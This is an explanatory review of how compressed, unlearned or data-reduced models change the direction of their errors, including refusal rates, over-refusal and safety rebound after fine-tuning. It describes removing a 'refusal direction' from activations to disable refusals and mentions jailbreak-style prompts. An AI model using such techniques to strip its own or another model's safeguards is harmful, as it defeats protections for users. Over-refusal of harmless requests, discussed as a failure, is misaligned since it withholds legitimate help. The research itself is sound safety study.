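# Which way models fail when capacity or training data is removed

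## What is removed, and how a direction of failure is measured

Neural networks are expensive to run, so people make cheaper copies of them. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, points out that the chat model on a laptop or phone is usually such a copy, often made by a third party with a single command, while the developer tested the original. Developers also remove material such as private records, copyrighted text or dangerous knowledge from models. Afterwards they usually run a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and if the changed model scores about as well as the original, they treat the two as interchangeable.

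A model's score can stay the same after capacity or training data is removed, even though its errors have changed. The new errors may be random, or they may consistently favor one kind of answer. An image classifier may pick its most common class more often, and a chat model may more often give a stock refusal or do whatever the user asks. A consistent tendency of this kind is a direction of failure. A model's default answer is the one it gives when the input contributes little. If the direction of failure were predictable, a developer could tell in advance whether a compressed chat model was likely to become more dangerous or only more annoying.

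### Five ways of taking something away

**Pruning** sets some of a network's weights (the numbers it learns in training) to zero, or deletes whole channels or layers. The share removed is called the sparsity. Pruning methods are designed to remove weights that contribute little to the output, and they can remove many of them. *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), a comparison of compression methods for language models, used a sparsity of 50%. The network loses connections, but in the simplest methods the remaining weights keep their exact values.

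**Quantization** keeps every weight but stores it with fewer bits. At 4 bits, a weight can take only sixteen values. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, simulated the simplest version. They split the weights into groups of 64, divided the largest absolute weight in each group by seven to get a step size, and rounded every weight in the group to a whole number of steps. If the largest weight is 0.70, the step is 0.10, so a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.30 and a weight of 0.04 becomes zero. In Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open language model, 4-bit rounding set about 16% of the weights to exactly zero, so quantization also prunes some weights. Other methods use more sophisticated rounding, and two copies with the same number of bits can differ. A build is one particular copy, made with one method and one setting.

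**Distillation** trains a student model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of a teacher model. The student learns to match the teacher's "softened" outputs, as *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) calls them. These are the teacher's probabilities for all possible answers, flattened somewhat so that the unlikely ones still count. With large language models, the student often starts as a pruned copy of its teacher because training one from scratch is too expensive. Distillation removes capacity, and much of what the student learns comes from the teacher's answers, including its mistakes.

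**Unlearning** is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge, the forget set, while keeping the rest, the retain set. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal result as a model retrained from scratch on the retain set alone. Retraining a large language model is usually too expensive, so developers approximate that result. A basic method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set, which makes its text less probable. Qiu and colleagues contrast unlearning with model editing, where the developer specifies a new fact to replace the old one. Unlearning need not specify a replacement. When gradient ascent makes one answer less probable, others must become more probable, but the developer hasn't chosen which. Other methods train the model toward substitute replies or a uniform spread over the vocabulary,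 so the direction of failure is partly a design decision.

**Data reduction** acts before or during training: the developer trains on a subset of the available data. The subset may be random. It may also come from a score, such as the "hard-to-learn" score in *Disentangling the Roles of Representation and Selection in Data Pruning* (2025), which averages the probability a model gave to an example's correct label over the rounds of training,

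$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p^{(t)}(y_i \mid x_i),$$

and keeps the examples with the lowest values. A third option is a content filter. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) screened pretraining text with a blocklist followed by a trained classifier, with the aim of keeping hazardous biology out of the model. Random cuts can be surprisingly harmless on average. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026), half the data gave accuracy close to that of the full set, and random choice was often as good as choice by difficulty or better. For the direction of failure the selection rule matters all the same. A random subset roughly preserves the proportions between common and rare classes, though it leaves fewer examples of each, whereas a score or a filter can change the proportions themselves.

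### Which inputs fail, and which answer they receive

Studies of these interventions often don't separate which inputs the changed model newly gets wrong from which answers it now gives for them. A list of newly failed inputs can show that rare or difficult cases are affected most, but only the answers can show whether the model falls back on a default answer.

Much of the early work on pruned classifiers looked at which inputs were affected. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) compared many pruned image classifiers with many unpruned ones and collected the images for which the two groups' most frequent predictions differed. It included these images regardless of their new label, and even if the unpruned networks had misclassified them. *As easy as PIE* (2025), a similar study of language models, found that on a set of Reuters news articles the disagreements were not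 concentrated in the most common class. This does not show whether the pruned models' new answers leaned toward that class. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020) came closer to measuring how the answers changed. It found that pruning a classifier of blond hair raised the rate of false negatives (blond hair labelled as not blond) more than the rate of false positives.

A hypothetical example shows how the two questions differ. There are 1,000 inputs, 900 of class A and 100 of class B, and compression changes the results as follows.

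| | Original | Compressed copy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on class A (of 900) | 870 | 890 |
| Correct on class B (of 100) | 70 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 94% | 94% |
| Recall for A | 96.7% | 98.9% |
| Recall for B | 70% | 50% |
| Inputs labelled A | 900 | 940 |
| Inputs labelled B | 100 | 60 |

Recall is the share of a class's examples that the model labels correctly. Accuracy is unchanged because 20 extra correct answers on class A offset the 20 extra errors on class B. Anyone who looks only at accuracy will call the copy equivalent, but the drop in recall for B shows that the copy does worse on that class. The last two rows show the direction of failure, since the copy answers "A" 40 more times than the original did.

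Those last rows are needed because a drop in recall for B doesn't by itself show that the copy labels more inputs as A than the original did. Suppose the copy had correctly labeled 850 inputs from class A and 50 from class B. Recall for B would again have fallen from 70% to 50%, far more than recall for A. Yet the copy would label 850 + 50 = 900 inputs as A, exactly as many as the original did. Twenty more inputs would have been mislabeled in each direction, and recall would have fallen more for B only because B has 100 inputs and A has 900. With more than two classes, a drop in recall is even weaker evidence, because the newly mislabeled B inputs could be spread over C, D and E.

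Khan and colleagues' experiment is an unusually clean test for a default answer in a language model. They gave Qwen3-0.6B multiple-choice questions and rotated the options so that each one, including the correct one, appeared equally often in slots A, B, C and D. The answer key therefore cannot explain a preference for any slot, and a model that attended only to content would choose each about a quarter of the time. To make the four slots even, about 53% of the 4-bit copy's choices would have to move, compared with 15% of the original's. When asked what would be most useful during a power failure, the original picked the flashlights and batteries in all four rotations, while the 4-bit copy picked slot A in all four, regardless of which option was there. It is less clear whether the rounding itself caused the preference. When Khan and colleagues replaced the rounding error with random noise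 of equal strength, one draw of the noise left the preference about as strong as in the original, and another more than doubled it.

### Churn, net shift and flips

The two main measures are churn and net shift. **Churn** is the share of items whose label changes between the original and the copy. **Net shift** is the change in an overall rate, such as the rate of answering "A" or the rate of refusing. In the table above, the net shift is 4 percentage points toward A, and churn is at least 4%, because at least 40 labels must have changed. Churn could be higher, since further changes in opposite directions would cancel out in the totals.

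Churn without a net shift is common. Kaya found that even 8-bit copies of three chat models changed the judged label on 3 to 10% of prompts, with no detectable net shift. *The Vulnerability Window* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) examines reward models, which score candidate answers so that a training process or selection step can favor the better one. A 4-bit copy of one reward model scored 88.38% on a benchmark of 2,985 comparisons, against 88.41% for the original. Sixty decisions had changed from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right.

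Published comparisons show much the same pattern. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 of them, each between a compressed model and its baseline. The median share of items that changed between right and wrong was about five times the median change in accuracy. In 145 comparisons the two accuracies were identical, and in 128 of those the models still differed in which items they got right. In the most extreme of these, a test of 198 items, 17.17% went from right to wrong and 17.17% went from wrong to right. These are only the comparisons that people happened to publish, and many are of older community builds, so they show how uninformative an unchanged score can be, but not how much a typical build changes.

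*The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) works out how much two models with equal accuracy can differ in which items they get right. If both have accuracy $\alpha$, the share of items that both get right can lie anywhere between $\max(0, 2\alpha - 1)$ and $\alpha$. At 60% accuracy, that share is between 20% and 60%. At the 94% of the example, it is between 88% and 94%, so a high score limits the hidden change, but up to 12% of the items could still have switched between right and wrong.

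The best-known measure of such switching is **flips**, which Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) defined in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* as the share of answers that change from correct to incorrect or from incorrect to correct. Across six quantization schemes and seven tasks, accuracy changed by 0 to 2% while flips reached 13.6%. The definition excludes changes from one wrong answer to another, because two wrong answers in free-form tasks almost never match word for word. Dutta and colleagues report that including these changes on multiple-choice tests would raise the numbers by 20 to 40%. The exclusion matters for studying defaults, because a model that shifts its wrong answers from many options to a single option registers no flips. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) uses the term differently, counting any change in the model's top choice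 of next token, right or wrong.

Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, split flips into drops (the original was right and the copy is wrong) and leapfrogs (the reverse). With $V$ flips among $N$ items, of which a fraction $f$ are leapfrogs,

$$\text{score}_{\text{copy}} = \text{score}_{\text{original}} + \frac{V(2f-1)}{N}.$$

For the reward model above, $V = 119$ and $f = 59/119$, which gives a change of $-1/2985$, the 0.03-point drop measured on the benchmark. "Direction" in this formula means better or worse. The formula holds whether or not a copy has a default, meaning a lean toward a particular answer.

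Dutta and colleagues found that the answers most likely to change were those with a low margin, the gap in probability between a model's chosen option and its runner-up. Wrong answers tend to have smaller margins, which helps explain why so many become right, even though only one of the three alternatives to a wrong answer on a four-option question is correct. For Llama2-70b chat on a broad exam-style benchmark, the average margin was 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, and one 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. In Shewale and colleagues' formula, if compression adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the margin $m$, a decision reverses with probability $\Phi(-|m|/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is about 16% for a margin of one $\sigma$ and 2% for a margin of two.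 The formula overstated the total number of reversals in all 30 settings they tried with ordinary reward models, but it correctly predicted that they would occur mostly at small margins, with at least 89% falling within two $\sigma$ of zero.

None of this requires a preferred direction. Felicio checked the close calls of 372 compressed or perturbed configurations and found that the change shrank the margin in a median of 50.4% of cases, about what chance would produce.

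### Refusal, and noise that looks like a direction

Symmetric noise can still produce a lopsided result, and this misleads people most easily when they measure refusal. A chat model refuses when it declines to do what the user asked, typically with a phrase such as "I can't help with that". Refusal varies in degree, and the grading scale in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) runs from a direct answer, through hedged or partial help, to a reply that blocks even safe related requests and scolds the user. A study that reports a single refusal rate has to choose where on such a scale refusal begins.

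Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request. *OR-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for it, gives the example of a model that will not answer "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?" Another example is refusing a shop owner who wants to know which common shoplifting methods to look out for.

Now suppose a chat model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, and compression does nothing except reverse each decision with probability 5%, regardless of what the request is. Of 100 harmful requests, 4.5 of the 90 refusals turn into compliance and 0.5 of the 10 compliant replies turn into refusals. The refusal rate falls to 86%. Of 100 harmless requests, 0.25 of the 5 refusals disappear and 4.75 new ones appear, so the rate rises to 9.5%. In general, a rate $r$ under flips with probability $p$ becomes

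$$r' = r + p(1 - 2r),$$

which moves every rate toward 50%. A tester with only harmful prompts would report that compression erodes safety. A colleague with only harmless prompts would report that it makes the model overcautious. Both would be describing the same noise. On an even mix of the two kinds of prompt, the overall refusal rate barely moves, from 47.5% to 47.75%.

A refusal test therefore needs both harmful and harmless prompts. A real shift toward compliance or refusal should move the refusal rates for both in the same direction. Kaya's study includes harmful requests as well as benign ones written in the style of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) sort their test prompts into four equal pools: harmful and refused, harmful and answered, harmless and refused,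 and harmless and answered.

By the same arithmetic, random reversals at 5% would have cut the number of inputs labelled A in the class A and class B example from 900 to 860. The copy labelled 940 inputs A, so reversals that are equally likely for every input cannot be the cause. But real reversals concentrate on inputs with low margins. If one group of inputs sits close to the decision boundary and another sits far from it, undirected noise will change the first group's rate and hardly affect the second's. Testing both kinds of prompt avoids the crudest mistake, but to rule out uneven margins as well, an experimenter has to damage the model at random by the same amount and compare the results.

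### The refusal direction

Refusal can also be measured inside the model. For each token, each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, that can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers record these points for a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, average each set, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The result is the **refusal direction**. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that removing the component along this direction from a chat model's activations largely disables its refusal of harmful requests, and that adding the direction makes the model refuse harmless ones.

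The refusal direction, a line in a model's activations, is different from a direction of failure, which is a pattern in the model's answers. The two might be connected. If compression error happened to push activations along that line, it could move refusal and over-refusal together, which is a sign of a real shift, whereas symmetric noise moves them in opposite directions. When Joad and colleagues deliberately strengthened the refusal direction, refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose in parallel.

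They also found that a single direction doesn't fully describe refusal. They computed separate directions for eleven kinds of prompt, including hate speech, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too vague to answer. Many of these directions were quite dissimilar, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Strengthening any of them had much the same effect on how often the models refused, and the difference was mainly in how they refused. Erasing them had more selective effects. Erasing the safety-related direction sharply reduced refusals of dangerous requests, but the models still declined roughly 30 to 50% of the requests that were vague, impossible or addressed to the model as if it were human.

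## Theories of why removal should push errors one way

Random noise can change many of a model's answers without favoring any one of them, so errors that mostly go in one direction must have another cause. Researchers have proposed several, mostly while explaining something else, such as unfairness in pruned classifiers or how easily further training undoes a chat model's safety behavior. Some of these theories predict only which inputs are at risk, while others also predict which answer the model will fall back on.

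### What can happen to a margin

A simple decomposition makes the theories easier to compare. It is bookkeeping and not a finding. Take a model that chooses between two answers, A and B, and let $m$ be A's score minus B's, so that the model answers A when $m$ is positive. The compressed copy's margin is then

$$m' = s \cdot m + b + \varepsilon,$$

where $s$ is a scaling factor, $b$ is an offset that is the same for every input, and $\varepsilon$ is noise that averages zero and has standard deviation $\sigma$.

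Multiplying the margin $m$ by a factor $s$ between 0 and 1 changes no decision by itself, because the margin keeps its sign. (It does matter if the model samples its answer from the probabilities. A margin of 2 in log-odds gives A an 88% chance, and halving the margin cuts that to 73%.) By Shewale and colleagues' formula, noise alone reverses a decision with probability $\Phi(-|m|/\sigma)$, whichever answer the model started with. Shrinking the margin raises this probability to $\Phi(-s|m|/\sigma)$, which still doesn't depend on the starting answer.

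Only the offset pushes errors one way. Suppose $s = 0.5$ and $b = -0.3$, and ignore the noise. An input with $m = +0.5$ ends up at $0.25 - 0.3 = -0.05$, so the answer changes from A to B. An input with $m = -0.5$ ends up at $-0.25 - 0.3 = -0.55$ and stays at B. Only one answer changed, although both originally had margins of the same size. Shrinking alone would have left the first input at 0.25, and the offset alone would have left it at 0.2, so changing its answer took both. Together they reverse every decision for A with a margin below 0.6, while the offset alone would reverse only those below 0.3.

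Anyone can fit such a line after the fact, so a useful theory has to predict the sign of $b$ before the measurement, or at least explain why some inputs have smaller or noisier margins.

### Small groups and steep losses

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, looked for the reason that pruning hurts some groups of people more than others in face classification. They define a group's excess loss, $R(a)$, as the rise in its average loss after pruning, where the loss is the penalty that training tries to minimize. Their bound is

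$$R(a) \le \|g_a\| \, \|\Delta\theta\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda(H_a)\,\|\Delta\theta\|^2 + O(\|\Delta\theta\|^3).$$

- $\|\Delta\theta\|$ is the size of the change in the weights. It grows with the share of weights removed and is the same for every group.
- $\|g_a\|$ is the length of the group's gradient, which measures how steeply the group's loss changes as the weights move away from where training left them.
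- $\lambda(H_a)$ is the largest eigenvalue of the group's Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. It measures how sharply the group's loss curves in the worst direction.
- The last term is a remainder that is negligible only if the weights change little.

The bound comes from a Taylor expansion of the loss, with each term replaced by its worst case. The algebra isn't specific to pruning, so the bound also covers rounding.

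Why should a small group have a larger gradient? Training stops, ideally, where the gradient of the overall loss is zero. That gradient is an average over the groups, weighted by size, so for two groups

$$\frac{|D_a|}{|D|}\,g_a + \frac{|D_b|}{|D|}\,g_b = 0, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \|g_b\| = \frac{|D_a|}{|D_b|}\,\|g_a\|.$$

When training has converged, the summed gradients of the two groups cancel. With 900 examples in group $a$ and 100 in group $b$, the average gradient of group $b$ is therefore nine times as long as that of group $a$ and points in the opposite direction.

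Tran and colleagues tested this by duplicating one group's examples up to twenty times. The gradient for men's faces was initially larger than the gradient for women's, but became smaller after enough duplication. Duplicating examples from three age groups had a similar effect.

The curvature term connects the bound to margins. For a two-class model that gives probability $p$ to one class, each example adds two terms to the bound on curvature, one proportional to $p(1-p)$ and one that grows with the model's error. $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the model is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure, so a group whose examples lie near the decision boundary is more exposed to harm from pruning. In the paper's experiments, groups with steep gradients also tended to have sharp curvature, and these groups had lower accuracy before pruning.

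All of this concerns exposure, and the equation for two groups does not determine which group gets worse. Because the gradients are opposed, a small change in the weights that raises the small group's loss by 0.09 lowers the large group's loss by 0.01, and the total loss over all 1,000 examples stays the same. That would fit the observation that the largest group's accuracy tended to rise under heavy pruning while the accuracy of small groups fell. But the equation equally allows the opposite change in the weights, which would lower the small group's loss by 0.09. The bound does not show this because it uses only the lengths of the vectors, not their directions. Curvature, by contrast, mostly raises the loss near a minimum, whichever way the weights move.

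The argument also has other gaps. With three or more groups, two large gradients can cancel each other and leave the smallest group with none, so smaller groups are no longer guaranteed to have larger gradients. If a network fits all its training examples almost perfectly, every group's gradient is near zero, and even a ninefold difference between groups is tiny. At high sparsity, the weights change so much that the remainder may outweigh the terms before it.

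A rise in loss doesn't determine whether the model gives a wrong answer, or which one it gives. If the groups are two classes, every new error on the rare class must be a prediction of the common one, but with five classes it could be a prediction of any of the other four.

### Falling back on the best constant answer

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, supply what the gradient theory lacks, a specific default answer. They studied networks that receive inputs unlike their training data, such as photographs with heavy noise added. A common belief holds that networks behave erratically on such inputs. Kang and colleagues found that the outputs often drift toward one fixed prediction, the optimal constant solution:

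$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i).$$

This is the best answer a model could give if it had to ignore its input. For a standard classifier, it is the mix of labels in the training data, so for a network trained on 90% cats and 10% dogs it would be "90% cat" for every image. For a model trained to predict a number under squared error, it is the average of the training values.

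Kang and colleagues explain that, during training, each layer's weights come to respond strongly to the small set of feature combinations that training images produce. Unfamiliar inputs produce features that fit those weights less well, so multiplying the two gives a weaker signal, which shrinks further at each later layer. The output then comes mostly from the bias terms, constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. They also argue that these constants, taken together, come close to the optimal constant solution, which they checked by setting the signal at a late layer to zero and reading off the output.

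The evidence covers eight datasets, including small photographs, sketches, skin lesions, faces and Amazon reviews. For each dataset, a simple classifier was trained to tell the new inputs from the training data, and its confidence was used as a measure of unfamiliarity. As this measure rose, predictions moved closer to the constant solution, across three loss functions and several architectures. The signal also shrank both with and without normalization layers, which rescale activations and might have been expected to prevent this.

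Predictions do not always move toward the constant. Images altered to fool a digit classifier produced a stronger internal signal than ordinary ones, and predictions moved away from the constant. A model that estimates age from faces reverted to the constant when the pictures were blurred, but when they were speckled with noise it guessed higher ages, perhaps because the rough texture resembled wrinkles.

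The mechanism also accounts for an offset. Suppose a margin consists of a part $u$ that depends on the input and a constant $c$, so that $m = u + c$. If something shrinks only the first part, the new margin is

$$s\,u + c = s\,m + (1-s)\,c,$$

which is the earlier decomposition with $b = (1-s)\,c$. In a training set with 90% of class A, the constant is $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ in favor of A. Take an input that the original assigns to B with a margin of $-1$, and let $s = 0.5$. The new margin is $-0.5 + 1.1 = +0.6$, and the answer changes to A. An input already at A with a margin of $+1$ moves to $+1.6$ and stays there. Shrinking the signal thus produces exactly the lean toward the majority that many people expect from compression. With balanced classes $c$ is zero and the lean disappears.

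That calculation assumes that compression weakens the input-dependent part and leaves the constant alone, which is a conjecture. Kang and colleagues changed the inputs and kept the weights fixed, but compression changes the weights. Pruning might weaken the input-dependent part because it deletes connections, though the surviving connections are often the ones that familiar inputs use most. Rounding moves weights up about as often as down, so it is less likely to shrink anything. Felicio found that compression widened the margins of close calls about as often as it narrowed them, which shows no general shrinkage, although noise would hide shrinkage most easily in close calls. Many language models, including the Llama family, also have no bias terms in their main layers, so the constant would have to come from somewhere else.

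In a follow-up, *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) proposed a constant answer for language models. These models first learn from a large amount of general text (pretraining) and then from a smaller set of examples of the desired behavior (fine-tuning). Some fine-tuning examples contain questions about things the model didn't learn in pretraining. The model can't work out the right answers, but it can reduce its loss by learning what sort of answer such questions usually get. On this account, it learns a "blind guess" and reuses it whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

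They tested the idea by changing only the labels of the unfamiliar examples. In one experiment with Llama 2 7B, the correct letters for familiar multiple-choice questions were spread evenly over A to D, while the unfamiliar questions had only B or C as targets. As new questions became less familiar, the model's predictions approached an even split between B and C. In a second version, with all targets spread evenly, the predictions approached an even split over all four letters.

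In a trivia experiment, researchers replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", and the model increasingly gave that reply to unfamiliar new questions. A control model received the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions, and it gave the reply about equally often whether the question was familiar or not. The difference therefore came from which questions had the labels, since both models received the same number.

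Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards, produced the same pattern. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a random guess among four options would average $0.25 \times 2 - 0.75 \times 3 = -1.75$ points. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, but abstained when abstaining scored 0.

If the conjecture carries over to compression, a chat model's default depends on a small part of its fine-tuning data, which outsiders usually can't see, rather than simply being its most common word or reply. A compressed model that has lost a fact might invent a plausible answer or admit ignorance, depending on choices the developer made before compression. However, Kang and colleagues measured unfamiliarity by how badly the *pretrained* model did on a question. A copy that has lost a fact through rounding may still process the question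 as a familiar one, and then nothing would trigger the blind guess.

### Rare cases that need capacity of their own

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) asks why large networks fit nearly all their training examples, including odd and mislabeled ones, when classical theory treats that as wasteful. Feldman attributes this to the long tail of real data. The class "bird" contains many subpopulations, such as a particular species photographed from below, and most of them are rare. In a dataset of $n$ examples, many subpopulations appear exactly once.

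Such a singleton may be an outlier that will never recur, so that learning its label is useless. Or it may represent a subpopulation that makes up about $1/n$ of all cases, so that learning it improves accuracy on the whole subpopulation. The learner can't tell which from one example, so the best policy is to memorize both kinds.

Feldman measures memorization as

$$\text{memorization of an example} = p_{\text{with}} - p_{\text{without}},$$

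where $p_{\text{with}}$ is the chance that a model labels the example correctly after training on the full dataset, and $p_{\text{without}}$ is the same chance after training without that example. If the two chances are 95% and 20%, the memorization value is 0.75. The main theorem, in its simplest case, puts a price on failing to fit singletons:

$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{best achievable error} + \tau_1 \times (\text{expected number of singletons not fitted}).$$

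Here $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that appears exactly once among the examples. Feldman calculates it for a standard long-tailed distribution with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, where the $i$-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. Failing to fit a singleton, the only example from its subpopulation, then lowers accuracy by at least about $0.47/n$. About 17% of the examples are singletons, so with ten balanced classes, a learner that doesn't fit them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy, when the best achievable error is about 15%.

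A model needs capacity to memorize labels that it can't infer from the rest of the data. Feldman lists model compression among the limits on memorization and argues that these limits reduce accuracy disproportionately on less frequent subgroups. A common subgroup has many examples that help the model predict each other's labels, so losing one stored detail hardly affects accuracy on that subgroup.

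The first half of this argument has some empirical support. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) estimated which training examples affect which test examples and found memorized images that substantially improved accuracy on visually similar test images. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to run this check on language tasks. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory to new combinations of rare features, which would mean that losing a memorized item can harm performance on more than the cases that resemble it. However, a survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), says it is unclear how far the theoretical settings apply to typical datasets.

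The theory applies most directly to data reduction, since the definition of memorization compares training with and without an example. It applies less directly to pruning and quantization, because the theorem concerns a learner that never fitted the rare examples, while a compressed model fitted them before it was compressed. Whether compression removes the memorized labels of rare examples first depends on where the network stores them and on what the compression method preserves.

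The second term in the definition suggests a possible pattern in the wrong answers. A model that has lost a memorized label should answer as though it had never seen the example, giving the label most common among similar examples. It would label an unusual bird seen from below as an aircraft if most dark shapes against the sky were aircraft. Similar examples will often come from a larger class, so errors should shift somewhat from rare classes to common ones, but they would go to common classes that resemble the example rather than to one universal default. Losing memorized labels can even help where those labels were wrong.

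### Springing back to pretraining

Elasticity is the only one of these theories that makes a direct prediction about safety behavior. Pretraining uses far more text than alignment, the later training that makes a model behave as its developer wants. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue from this imbalance that a disturbed model keeps what it learned from the larger dataset and loses what it learned from the smaller one.

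One paper treats a language model as a compression program, because a model that predicts text well can also encode it briefly. How well the model compresses a dataset therefore measures how well it fits that dataset. Suppose a model has learned from a large dataset $D_1$ and a small one $D_2$, and is then trained on a little of a third dataset. The paper proves that the fit to $D_2$ changes faster than the fit to $D_1$ by a factor on the order of $|D_1|/|D_2|$. If pretraining used 10,000 times as much text as alignment, the fit to the alignment data would degrade about 10,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. The paper compares this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weak spring much further than the stiff one.

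The theorem rests on strong simplifications, so the experiments matter more. It assumes that the model learned from all three datasets together, although real training goes through them in order, and that the data has a particular mathematical form. In the first set of experiments, Ji and colleagues saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning. They then trained earlier versions on text written by later ones, and later versions on text written by earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier versions' text gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, although the gap ranged from 0.2268 against 0.3229 to 0.1719 against 0.1721.

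The comparison has a weakness, too. The two directions use different target texts, and the loss also depends on how predictable a text is.

The second set of experiments tested what they call rebound. They fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe replies, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models with more of the first training started the second round performing better, but their performance fell faster before leveling off. The initial fall was steeper in larger models, across a range of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and in versions of one small model that had more pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) uses this account as its theoretical basis.

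Training a model on unsafe replies pushes it toward unsafe replies, so the rebound tests don't show which way a neutral disturbance would push it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) comes closer to a neutral test. It trained chat models further on about 728 million tokens of harmless conversations, and their rates of misaligned answers stayed roughly where post-training had left them instead of returning to their levels at the end of pretraining.

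Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, reproduced the rebound but explain it differently. They found that it also happens in the other direction, with models they had trained to misbehave returning to normal after a few steps on harmless data. That result alone is compatible with elasticity, since both kinds of model return to where they began. But models trained on safe replies from a single template lost their safety faster than models trained on varied replies, even from the same starting level and even when the later data had nothing to do with safety.

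Some traces of the first training also survived, which a pull toward pretraining alone doesn't explain. After one model's behavior had returned to its starting level, the model still gave the earlier safe replies a typical probability of about 35% per token, compared with 25% before any of this training.

In the simplest version of their theory, the rebound is proportional to

$$-P\,C_{+} + (1-P)\,C_{-},$$

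where $P$ is the probability of an aligned reply, and $C_{+}$ and $C_{-}$ measure how narrowly the model's aligned and misaligned replies concentrate on a few tokens. If the two are equally narrow, this becomes $C(1-2P)$. Random reversals change a refusal rate in the same proportion, $1-2r$, and also push it toward 50%. A fall in refusals of harmful requests therefore can't distinguish a rebound of this kind from noise. Huang and colleagues present their experiments as consistent with the theory and not as a direct measurement of the forces.

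None of these studies pruned or quantized anything. In Huang and colleagues' theory, the rebound is part of a training update, so it could arise in unlearning, distillation or repair training after pruning, but rounding involves no such update. Simple rounding makes the effect of alignment fine-tuning noisier but doesn't undo it on average, even though fine-tuning changes weights only slightly. With a step of 0.10, a weight that fine-tuning moved from 0.31 to 0.33 rounds to 0.30 either way, so the change is lost. But a weight that moved from 0.34 to 0.36 goes from 0.30 to 0.40 after rounding, five times the original change. If weights are spread evenly between the steps, a change of 0.02 vanishes in 80% of cases and grows to 0.10 in the other 20%, so the average change is still 0.02.

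If elasticity does extend to compression, models should refuse both harmful and harmless requests less often, because they learn to refuse mainly after pretraining. Under the blind-guess theory, they could instead refuse more often, provided their fine-tuning data paired unfamiliar questions with refusals.

| Theory | Rare classes | Rare facts | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin decomposition | More errors where margins are small; a lean toward the common class only if the offset favors it | More changes where margins are small; no particular replacement | Noise moves rates toward 50%; an offset moves refusal of harmful and harmless requests the same way |
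| Group gradients | Greater exposure for small groups and those near the boundary; no particular wrong answer | The same, if rare facts behave like a small group | Greater exposure for scarce or borderline kinds of request; no direction |
| Reversion to a constant answer (conjecture for compression) | Errors go to the commonest class | A plausible guess or "I don't know", depending on fine-tuning | Toward whatever reply unfamiliar fine-tuning examples received |
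| Long-tail memorization | Rare subpopulations fail first and take the label of similar, commoner cases | Rare facts disappear first | Unusual requests are misjudged; no overall direction |
| Elasticity (conjecture for pruning and quantization) | No prediction for a classifier trained in one stage | Facts from fine-tuning fade before facts from pretraining | Refusal falls for harmful and harmless requests |

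## Experiments on pruned and quantized image classifiers

Image classifiers are the easiest models on which to test the theories' predictions about rare classes, because the possible answers are fixed and every test image has a label. The networks also need little enough compute that researchers can train dozens of them and separate the effect of compression from random variation between training runs.

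### The first large comparisons

Sara Hooker and colleagues at Google began this line of work with *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*. They used three collections of photographs: ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object), CIFAR-10 (ten kinds, in very small pictures) and CelebA (celebrity faces). For each collection and each level of pruning, they trained 30 networks from scratch, gradually removing the smallest weights during training. They also trained 30 unpruned networks for comparison. For every class, they subtracted each network's overall accuracy from its accuracy on that class, then used a statistical test to check whether this difference had changed between the unpruned and pruned networks. A class whose accuracy fell only as much as overall accuracy didn't count as affected.

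| ImageNet networks | Accuracy | Classes significantly affected | Images whose most frequent label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 76.68% | – | – |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
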